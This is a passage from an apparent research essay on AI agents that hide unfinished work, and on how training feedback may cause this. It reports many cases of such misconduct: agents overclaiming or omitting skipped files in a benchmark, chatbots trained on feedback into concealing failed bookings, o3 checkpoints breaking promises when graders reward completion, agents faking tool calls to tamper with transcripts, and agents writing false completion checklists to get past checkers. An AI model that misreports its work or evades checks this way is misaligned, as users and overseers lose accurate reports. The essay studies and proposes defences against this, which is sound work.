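OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, puts more of the blame on timing. It says the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This idea is related to hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing the consequences. For agents, delaying ratings would help only if users discovered the missing work before giving their ratings.

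In the longer account, OpenAI also committed to changes that don't depend on users discovering anything. It said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and would add sycophancy tests to its approval process. Under the same policy, frequent overclaims could delay the release of an agent that users liked, if OpenAI had a test that compared the agent's reports with its work.

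## Whether these preferences make agents hide what they skipped

Agents often leave requested work undone without saying so. Showing that they learned this from raters, reward models or users is harder, because it requires an experiment in which training changes how candid a model is. Researchers have run such experiments on small models in simulated conversations. Tests of partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 provide indirect evidence about larger models.

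### How often agents hide unfinished reviews

Smyth and colleagues built their file reviews into a benchmark called OverclaimBench, released in September 2026. Twelve models reviewed a billing service, an infrastructure configuration, a payments release, a collection of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each model attempted each review 20 times, which left 1,140 runs after Gemini's refusals. The researchers didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and each collection fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of every proprietary model. In the prompts, they put no pressure on the agents to claim success and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

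A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its subagents, the helper agents it can delegate work to. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. Agents overclaimed in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. They admitted it in the remaining 19.6%.

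Every model misled in most of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, but in different ways. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs and simply did not mention the unfinished work in 65.9%. Opus 5 overclaimed in 59.0% and never simply omitted the unfinished work. Counting only false statements would make Grok seem far more honest than Opus 5, although Opus 5 admitted unfinished work more often (in 41% of incomplete runs, against 24%).

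Agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection claimed to have reviewed the whole collection about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

The planted defects show how much the unread files mattered:

| What the agent did | Share of planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and didn't disclose it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
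| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, though the difficult proof review accounts for part of that. This link between candor and weaker work could affect training even if graders didn't dislike candor. Suppose a grader gives each run a single score based only on the defects found. The candid runs would score lowest on average, and training would make everything in them less likely, including the admission. The effect would be smaller if training compared only runs on the same task.

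### Why real sessions give a lower figure

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found a much lower rate of serious cases in ordinary use. The study, by the AI research organization Transluce, covered about 8,600 coding sessions, some from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. An AI judge checked the sessions for overselling, meaning messages from the agent that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supported. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

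Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a plan, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each one and saved the decisions in a file, where other agents would treat them as settled. Claiming to have read 40 files after opening 31 might not meet this standard unless the user relied on the claim to release the software, or the agent had noted in its reasoning that the claim was false.

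Transluce also reports how often the judge found overselling of any severity, which makes the two studies easier to compare:

| Where | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench, incomplete runs | Overclaim or omission | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench, all runs | Overclaim or omission | 54.6% |
| OverclaimBench, all runs | Overclaim | 35.9% |
| SWE-chat sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
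| Transluce's own sessions | Any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |

Most of the difference between 80% and 2% therefore comes from the choice of denominator and the severity threshold. The match between 35.9% and 34.7% is probably a coincidence. The judge of real sessions also counted statements such as "all tests pass" when the agent had never run the tests, even if the agent had done everything the user asked. It judged each session by its worst moment, so a false claim counted even if the agent later corrected it.

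Other differences lower the figure for real sessions. Everyday requests include many small jobs that agents finish easily, whereas Smyth and colleagues chose large collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Omissions are also hard to find in a long transcript. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of the unopened files, but Transluce's judge had to notice omissions without one. Zhang and colleagues decided not to measure laziness for a similar reason. The gap between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions has no clear explanation because the users, tasks and models all differed.

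### Training a chatbot on a booking that fails

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether feedback can teach a model to hide a failure. In one task, a simulated user asked a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the chatbot's booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool or its output, and tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error.

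The chatbot and the simulated user were both copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The chatbot's copy had already received safety training and behaved well at the start. In each round, the researchers trained it toward the behavior the simulated users rated best and away from the behavior they rated worst, then started the next round with the updated model.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned three ways to avoid mentioning the error. Sometimes it told users that the booking had succeeded, which is an overclaim. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. And sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, perhaps by asking for more details. This last behavior is close to an omission.

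This is the clearest evidence that training on feedback can make a model less candid, because the researchers could compare the same model before and after training. The test was also harsher than what most agents face, because the chatbot could not make the booking succeed and could only improve its score by changing what it told the user. An agent that has opened 31 of 40 files can also improve its score by opening the other nine. The study tested outright failures with simulated users who reacted immediately, so it doesn't show how strongly feedback from real users would push an agent to hide that it only partly finished a task.

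Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the lying by using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking instead. Similarly, if a developer penalizes only false statements, an agent reviewing files might stop writing "I reviewed all 40 files" and submit reports that don't mention how many it read.

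In another task, simulated users discussed personal problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. An agent that can tell which users check its work might similarly learn to be candid with them and overclaim to everyone else. Williams and colleagues did not test this, and the agent in the booking task did not need to tell users apart because none of them could see the tool.

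Problematic behavior also increased when the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, so a developer would have needed a test that compared the chatbot's statements with what its tools had returned.

### Whether RLHF makes errors more convincing

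The booking experiment used simulated users, but in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct, and ten students had ten minutes each to check a program. The researchers trained two question-answering models, one using a reward model built from judgments of similar answers and the other using a reward model built from general chatbot preferences.

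There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues imitated the students' checking. The students usually wrote a few simple tests, and training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This table shows how often evaluators approved an output that was actually wrong, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

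| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the models were trained, although the models were barely more accurate. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

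These results would fit the theory that RLHF rewards whatever looks best to a rater with limited information. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its findings. The bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim.

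Carroll also helped lead the booking study, and so does not doubt that feedback can teach deception. In another version of their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans'*, the three researchers accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute whether the study they criticize demonstrated it. Unless someone reproduces the increases that study reported with working code, those results add little to the case about agents. Even if someone does, evidence about wrong answers would not by itself show that agents leave gaps undisclosed.

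### What o3 learned about its graders

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI wrote in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that o3, a deployed model, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's account deserves some weight because the company could inspect the training and the graders, which outside researchers can't. But it is a diagnosis, which is weaker evidence than training two versions of o3 with different graders and comparing their reports would be.

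OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Smyth and colleagues didn't test a version without the training, so it may still have had an effect. An agent that learns to admit that a task is impossible may also still not admit that it stopped partway through a possible one.

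In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research ran experiments on o3 to learn whether the model behaved honestly for its own sake or because it expected a grader to reward honesty. They examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from a training run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

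The researchers changed the model's beliefs by further training it on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned that graders reward honesty while leadership wants the task completed at all costs. The first copy should have behaved more honestly if the model acted only on what it thought leadership wanted, and the second if it acted on what it thought graders rewarded.

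In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its coding task only by using that tool. This is how often it broke the promise, from about 300 attempts in each condition:

| Checkpoint | Taught that graders reward completion | Taught that graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

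The late checkpoint followed the grader's preferences far more strongly than the early one did. Before training on any of the documents, it already broke the promise almost 87% of the time, so nearly all of the 78-point difference came from teaching it that graders reward honesty. This would be expected if earlier training had already taught it that graders reward completion, but the experiment doesn't show where the original behavior came from.

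A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In the invented documents, agents were blocked from finishing a task, and graders rewarded them either for secretly breaking a rule to finish or for honestly admitting failure. That choice resembles the one between an overclaim and a candid report, although the coding test measured whether the model kept a promise, not what it wrote in a final report.

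The results suggest that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it expects a grader to reward. This gives some hope that models can be trained to be candid, because the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may stop being honest once it thinks nobody is checking. The checkpoints also sometimes put the grader's preferences ahead of the user's on harmless questions of coding style, and this tendency grew during training. The released o3 also received safety training, so it may behave differently from these checkpoints.

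### Graders that don't share human tastes

Even if scoring does teach agents to overclaim, human preferences may have little to do with it, because programs and AI judges score much of the work that agents do in training. A program can pass work that people would reject. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would have refused to merge many of the code changes that an automated grader passed.

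An agent trained on such tests could learn to do incomplete work even if no one prefers it. But a test suite that runs only the code doesn't evaluate the final report, so the same code gets the same score whether the agent admits the gap or overstates what it did. Pressure to hide the gap would have to come from a grader that reads the report, or from habits the agent learned elsewhere.

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mostly blames tasks that are hard to check. He calls the resulting behavior "apparent-success-seeking", a broad tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects that training rewarded agents for skipping parts where they might visibly fail and then not mentioning it. In his experience, agents were most likely to skip tricky parts when it wasn't immediately apparent whether they had completed them. He thinks the agents had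 a jumble of habits that happened to score well, and that they weren't deliberately sabotaging the work or pursuing one coherent goal.

Some of Greenblatt's examples suggest that agents had learned to get past a checker. His software let an agent stop only after it stated in writing that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. Agents sometimes wrote this when it was clearly false. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, agents often described it as a documented limitation or blamed time constraints that didn't exist, and these excuses often persuaded the reviewer. The agents were much more responsive when a human hinted that something was missing. This pattern would fit training against AI judges, though Greenblatt hasn't seen the training.

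Human preferences could still matter indirectly. An AI judge may have learned its standards from human comparisons, and a company may choose graders by how well they agree with people. But if the problem lies mainly in automated grading, changing how human raters work would not be enough to fix it.

### Habits from easier tasks

Alternatively, Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents learned to announce completion on training tasks they could always finish. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization: learning a goal that earns full reward in training but differs from the intended one.

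This explanation fits the finding that the problem gets worse on difficult work. Smyth and colleagues support that finding by citing METR's observation that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. But biased grading would also produce this pattern, because an agent that finishes an easy task has nothing to hide. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often training tasks ended in partial completion and how graders scored candid reports of it.

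The booking experiment shows that penalizing disclosure can suppress it, but not that this happened to the agents in OverclaimBench. Those agents may have received few penalties for disclosure and equally few rewards.

### Agents that run out of room

A limited budget of text or time could explain why agents stop early. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 often ended its work just before filling its context window of 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens, tended to stop early after about 500,000 to 700,000. He suggests that training may have rewarded finishing sooner, or that agents failed whenever they exceeded the limit. In either case, an agent could learn to stop before completing the task.

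Limited context space can't directly explain most of the unopened files in OverclaimBench. Four of the five file collections would each have filled at most 27% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, and the fifth would have filled 76%. The agents could have learned to stop early under tighter limits in training and kept doing so when they had plenty of space.

A budget also doesn't explain why an agent fails to mention that it stopped, since "I did not open the last nine files" takes up almost no room. An agent might leave that out if admitting a gap usually led to more work, for example because a checker sent the task back, but then it would be hiding the gap because of how others reacted to candor.

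### Agents that lose track

An agent could also report full coverage because it has lost track of what it did. Delegation makes this more likely, since the agent that writes the final report may see only its subagents' summaries. Smyth and colleagues had six models repeat the reviews, telling them in some runs to use subagents and in others not to. They ran each condition 600 times:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
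|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Delegation prevented many misleading reports by getting more of the work done, but when a gap remained, the agent was even less likely to disclose it. The agent may have relied on its subagents' summaries and not known that files were missing. The reviews that remained incomplete may also have had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook. Poor tracking across agents can't explain the 80.7%, though, because those agents did all their own reading.

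An agent working alone can also lose track of what it has checked. In the proof review, some agents read a faulty step, restated it correctly without noticing the change, and then certified that they had checked every line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the agents had recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof. Such an agent might not be able to report its mistake even if admitting it earned the highest possible score.

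In other cases, the agent had the information it needed. In one session from Zhang's study, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had deleted a failing test, but told the user that the integration tests had been converted and didn't mention the deletion. When Greenblatt asked agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. But asking may prompt an agent to look back at its transcript for the first time, so a truthful answer shows that the agent could easily have found the gap, not that it knew about the gap when it wrote the report.

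### The links that experiments have tested

The suspicion that scoring discourages candor rests on four linked claims. The best-tested is that if a grader dislikes admissions of incomplete work, training can teach a model to avoid them, which the booking experiment showed in small models. Højmark and colleagues also report that a larger model can adjust its honesty to what it believes graders want.

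The evidence only partly supports the claim that these preferences make agents hide skipped work in real use. Agents do hide gaps from users, but researchers have not shown that the same agents would have disclosed more if their training had scored candor differently. OpenAI's account of o3 comes closest to showing this. It attributes the behavior to the graders but doesn't establish that they reflected a human preference.

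The remaining claims are that people prefer overclaims to candid reports of the same work and that graders reproduce this preference. For partly completed agent tasks, both still rest mainly on inference, because the ratings of refusals and hedges come from question answering and the rewritten messages that fooled AI judges came from tasks that had failed outright.

A developer could test much of this chain in one experiment by training two copies of an agent on file reviews that are too long to always finish. One copy's graders would see only the final report, while the other's would also see a list of the files the agent had opened. If agents learn to hide gaps when they are scored on the report alone, the first copy should disclose fewer gaps in new reviews. If both copies hide gaps equally often, poor tracking or habits from earlier training would become more likely explanations.

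## Showing raters the work, or asking them later

Most raters and users score an agent's report before they know whether it is true. A developer can give them evidence of what the agent did, or wait to ask for a score until they have seen how the work turned out. Neither change requires people to value honesty more than they already do.

### A count of what the agent opened

The easiest evidence to provide is a line beside the report that reads "Files opened: 31 of 40", which a rater could read in seconds. A program can produce it by comparing the files the user asked about with those whose contents the agent received. Smyth and colleagues computed such counts from transcripts without using a model to judge anything.

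An agent can open a file without reading much of it, though. In OverclaimBench, agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs where they opened every file. If training rewarded the number of files opened, an agent could learn to read one line of each. A developer could make this harder by also showing raters the share of lines read. That share matters because agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't.

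A count also needs a request with countable parts. "Review these 40 files" supplies a total, but "make the checkout page faster" does not.

### A list of actions

A list of the agent's actions covers more kinds of work. It records which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, but leaves out most of the files' contents and the commands' output. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested whether an AI reader could use such records, called ledgers, to tell if agents had broken various rules. A model with 12 billion parameters was at least as accurate with a short written ledger as with the whole transcript on all eight sets of rules, and significantly more accurate on four. The ledgers failed when the evidence was in long file contents or command outputs. A ledger could therefore show that an agent never opened the exports folder, but probably not whether it had understood the refund code.

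The list is less useful if the agent writes it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and describes each step. During a food order, the agent's log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In another task, participants asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find. Only three of the six participants affected by that estimate noticed it. Many participants also found the descriptions long and repetitive. A list compiled by the software that runs the agent would at least not repeat the agent's mistakes about its own actions.

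### Claims linked to evidence

A more laborious approach is to start with the report and look for the evidence behind each claim. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent cut a code checker's output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." A reader shown that line beside the claim could have seen that the check had finished, but not whether it had found any errors.

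Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this kind of checking. It takes in a complete report and the transcript up to that point. Using GPT-6 Astra, it picks out the claims that the transcript can test and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the relevant evidence and its reasons. "Unfaithful" covers claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that go further than the evidence does. The researchers compared it with the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims from 409 real coding reports:

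| | FaithDetector | One-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that really were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for both labels | 93.06% | 80.42% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector caught about 420 of them while wrongly flagging about 40 others. For example, it correctly flagged a report that described "infinite scroll" on a page that had a "Load more" button. In another case, an agent reported that a standard installation command had created a file. The command normally does create that file, but FaithDetector wrongly flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked.

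The detector could perform worse in training. If agents became more honest and only 5% of their claims were unfaithful, about a third of its alarms would be false at the same error rates. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, which they could do by switching from overclaims to omissions.

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, let the reader judge the agent's work. Their tool runs alongside a coding agent, saves its messages, commands and results, and turns them into a graph. A program first copies and indexes the original records. A language model then groups related records, such as a command and its output, and arranges the groups into phases like inspecting, editing and testing. It also adds labeled links, for example to show that a test result supports a claim. A reviewer can start at a claim in the final report and follow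 the links back to the original records.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent added a route-finding function to a software library and reported a passing test run. The graph showed that it had tested the main behavior first, then added a fix for missing locations and tested the fix separately. A reviewer could therefore see which behavior each test covered.

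The researchers did not measure how accurate the graphs were or whether they helped reviewers catch errors. They caution that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested a similar method on factual claims instead of agents' work. The method flagged 1,270 of 1,435 claims that the evidence contradicted, failed to support or only partly supported. But it also flagged 295 of 900 well-supported claims, so a reviewer would have had to recheck about a third of them.

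Missing work is especially hard to catch with a tool that links claims to evidence, because an agent leaves no record of a file it never opened. A graph of the payments review could link "I reviewed all 40 files" to records of the 31 files the agent did read, and the claim would look well supported. Someone would still have to check those records against the list of 40 to find the nine it skipped.

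### The full transcript

The full transcript contains the most evidence and takes the longest to check. According to Cursor, an agent's run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. A transcript of 300,000 tokens would be roughly 225,000 words, or 15 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

Raters can search a run instead of reading all of it, and better software helps. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about agents' runs, such as how an agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. They answered 93% correctly with a viewer designed for long runs, compared with 80% using another dashboard, and they were faster. But participants knew from the questions what to look for, whereas a rater who reads "I reviewed all 40 files" has to think of checking the number.

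Even a complete transcript may be unreliable if the agent can alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software therefore needs to keep its record where the agent can't write to it.

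### When an AI helper misleads the rater

Software can shorten the search by pointing raters to the important parts, but people may then trust it too much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this by asking another 12 participants to check an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants used either the original step-by-step display or a new one with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the relevant steps.

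Accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the checklist, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. The reported results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found those errors faster with the checklist (in 230 seconds instead of 271), but when they approved a wrong answer, they were more confident (4.8 out of 7, against 3.6). The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand, ticking a requirement whenever the agent had recorded that it was met. They suggest that the resulting false ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

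An AI helper may do less harm if raters don't see its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations and reached a verdict on each sentence. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, and varied how much of its work the raters saw.

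Seeing only search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was about the same with this help (64.0%) as without it (61.5%). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where it was right, but lowered accuracy significantly below that of raters without help where it was wrong. For agents' reports, this would favor showing raters the names of the nine unopened files without a label such as "unfaithful".

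In a later round, however, when the pool of raters had more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy. A developer would have to keep testing whether these aids still improve accuracy.

Time is another constraint. Raters in the main experiments checked about 14 sentences an hour on average. The reports used to test FaithDetector contained about six checkable claims on average, so checking a report at that speed would take about 25 minutes. Jain and colleagues saved time by sending people only the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, about 15% of the total. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Adding the raters raised accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they also saw the AI's evidence. A company could similarly let software check simple coverage claims and have people check the uncertain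 ones.

These experiments involved facts and answers, not partially completed work. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) describes a planned test that is closer to this case. Reviewers will see an agent's code changes alone, with the raw transcript, or with extracted evidence, and the main measure will be how often they approve incorrect changes.

### Evidence and the size of the scored step

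A developer has to decide what evidence a grader may inspect and, separately, how much of the run each score covers. Smyth and colleagues give two examples from agent training. In WebRL, the grader can inspect the whole run but gives it a single score. AgentPRM also scores intermediate steps.

In the 40-file case, a grader with the whole transcript could detect the overclaim and lower the run's score. But if the run got only one score, training would also discourage the agent's 31 useful file readings. Scoring each step would let the grader reward those readings and penalize the false sentence "I reviewed all 40 files". A grader that couldn't see which files the agent had opened would still reward that sentence, even if it scored each step and the final report separately.

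### Simulating what happens next

Raters can also judge an agent's work by its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chatbots that advised customers about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot saw the true features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. For example, a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution depended on the chatbot to say which models had it.

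In the ordinary version of training, a simulated customer talked to the chatbot, made a decision and immediately compared the service with another conversation's. In the researchers' version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulated the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television didn't have 8K resolution, and the customer gave feedback only after learning that outcome.

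The simulation can be imperfect, but it must generate the outcome independently of what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot can then still influence whether the customer buys the television, but it can't improve the simulated television by praising it. With immediate feedback, the chatbot is rewarded for the customer's expectations, which praise can raise.

Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people shopping tasks with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated their satisfaction after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product. The researchers measured real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option:

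| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from products returned | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing, yet they were initially as satisfied as customers of the second. In one example, the first chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while a chatbot trained on hindsight admitted that none did. Honest advice barely reduced immediate satisfaction here, and it increased satisfaction as soon as people learned the outcome.

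This is some of the strongest evidence that changing when people give feedback can make a model more honest. But a language model supplied the training feedback, and the chatbots were small models that answered questions about a table of known facts. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would not have received a lower second rating for it.

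An agent's work is harder to simulate. To show the consequences of releasing the payments service, the simulator would have to be told that nobody had reviewed the export code, and preferably whether that code contained a flaw. A developer could plant a flaw there, as Smyth and colleagues did in their file collections, and take the list of unopened files from the transcript. The simulator could then show the rater that customer data had leaked after the release. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations.

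### Asking real users later

In a product, a company could wait for real consequences by asking for a rating after the user has run the code, merged the changes or made the release, rather than when the final report appears. It could also ask a more specific question than "Are you satisfied?", such as "Did you later find that anything you asked for was missing?" Tracking whether edits persist already uses later events in a similar way.

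Real ratings show why users have to notice the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, and many of them expressed regret. These conversations were rated thumbs-up much less often than average. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false were rated thumbs-up more often than average, apparently because those users hadn't realized it was false. The ratings concern advice and personal beliefs, not agents' work, but a user who never discovers the unopened files is in a similar position, and waiting longer to ask for a rating won't change it.

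Waiting for ratings also slows training. Cursor starts each training cycle with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of its model. If it released a new version every five hours, a rating that arrived after two weeks would apply to a model 67 versions old. Some users would never reply, and those who did might remember the software better than the report. Simulated outcomes are available immediately but introduce their own errors, so a developer has to weigh those errors against the delay. As a compromise, a developer could use immediate signals for frequent updates, then use delayed ratings every few weeks to check whether those signals still predict what users think later.

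### What each change exposes in the 40-file case

The two changes would affect the three reports on the payments review differently:

| What the rater or user learns | Overclaim | Omission | Candid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of files opened | Exposed | Exposed | Confirmed |
| List of actions | Exposed if the rater compares it with the 40 files | Exposed in the same way | Confirmed by the same comparison |
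| Verdict from FaithDetector | Probably exposed | Possibly missed, since the report contains no false claim of full coverage | Probably confirmed |
| Graph from LEDGER | Exposed if the rater notices which files are absent | Exposed in the same way, but with no explicit claim to prompt a check | Confirmed by the same comparison |
| Full transcript | Exposed if the rater searches for the missing files | Exposed in the same way, but with less to prompt a search | Confirmed by a search |
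| Consequences of the release | Exposed if a flaw in the nine files causes trouble and the user traces it | Exposed in the same way | Useful if the user has the nine files reviewed first |

For a request like this one, the count is the easiest evidence to provide and the hardest to overlook. Scoring by the count also penalizes an omission as heavily as an overclaim, which a detector of false claims may not do. But the count is 31 for all three reports, so the candid report scores higher only if the rater also objects to being misled.

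A later rating can reward candor without that objection. After either misleading report, the user may release nine unreviewed files, while the candid report gives them a chance to find any flaw before release. But the files may contain no flaw, or none that surfaces in time for the rating. If trouble appeared after 20% of releases, that would be below the 31% checking threshold calculated earlier for a moderate penalty. A serious data leak could lower the rating enough to offset its rarity, but only if training used the size of the rating and not just which report was rated higher.

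## Scoring the report separately from the work

Even a rater who knows that the agent opened only 31 of the 40 files has to decide how much credit to give for an honest admission. If the rater gives one overall score, nobody can separate that credit from the rater's opinion of the work.

### What one overall choice leaves out

Suppose a rater compares two attempts at the payments review. One agent opened all 40 files and said so, while the other opened 31 and named the nine it had skipped. The rater reasonably prefers the agent that finished. But the preference data record only the winner, so a reward model could learn either to favor finished reviews or to mark down any report that mentions unopened files. If it learns the second, an agent that has stopped at 31 files has a reason to hide the nine it skipped.

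More comparisons like this one wouldn't settle the question, because the admission would always come with less work. Comparing real runs can also make candor look worse than it is, because agents that admit gaps may have done weaker work in other ways, as they had in OverclaimBench.

An overall score also fails when the work is better than the report. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that correctly created four to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the real total was 10. A rater who can give only one score must either mark down good work or let a false statement pass.

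### Matched pairs

A developer can hold the work constant by writing a matched pair of final reports for the same run. For a run in which the agent opened 31 files and left nine unopened, both reports would give the same findings in about the same length and tone, but one would disclose the nine unopened files and the other would claim full coverage. If raters consistently prefer one, the reason must be a difference between the reports.

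Fein and colleagues used the same method on reward models, comparing identical answers with and without a hedge. For coding agents, Yang and colleagues propose comparing overstated, faithful and over-hedged reports of the same work. They haven't tested how training on such comparisons would affect the work itself.

Even with a matched pair, raters who see only the reports may choose the one that overclaims either because they believe it or because they dislike reading that work is incomplete. An experiment can separate these explanations by telling some raters what the agent did.

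### An experiment to measure the penalty

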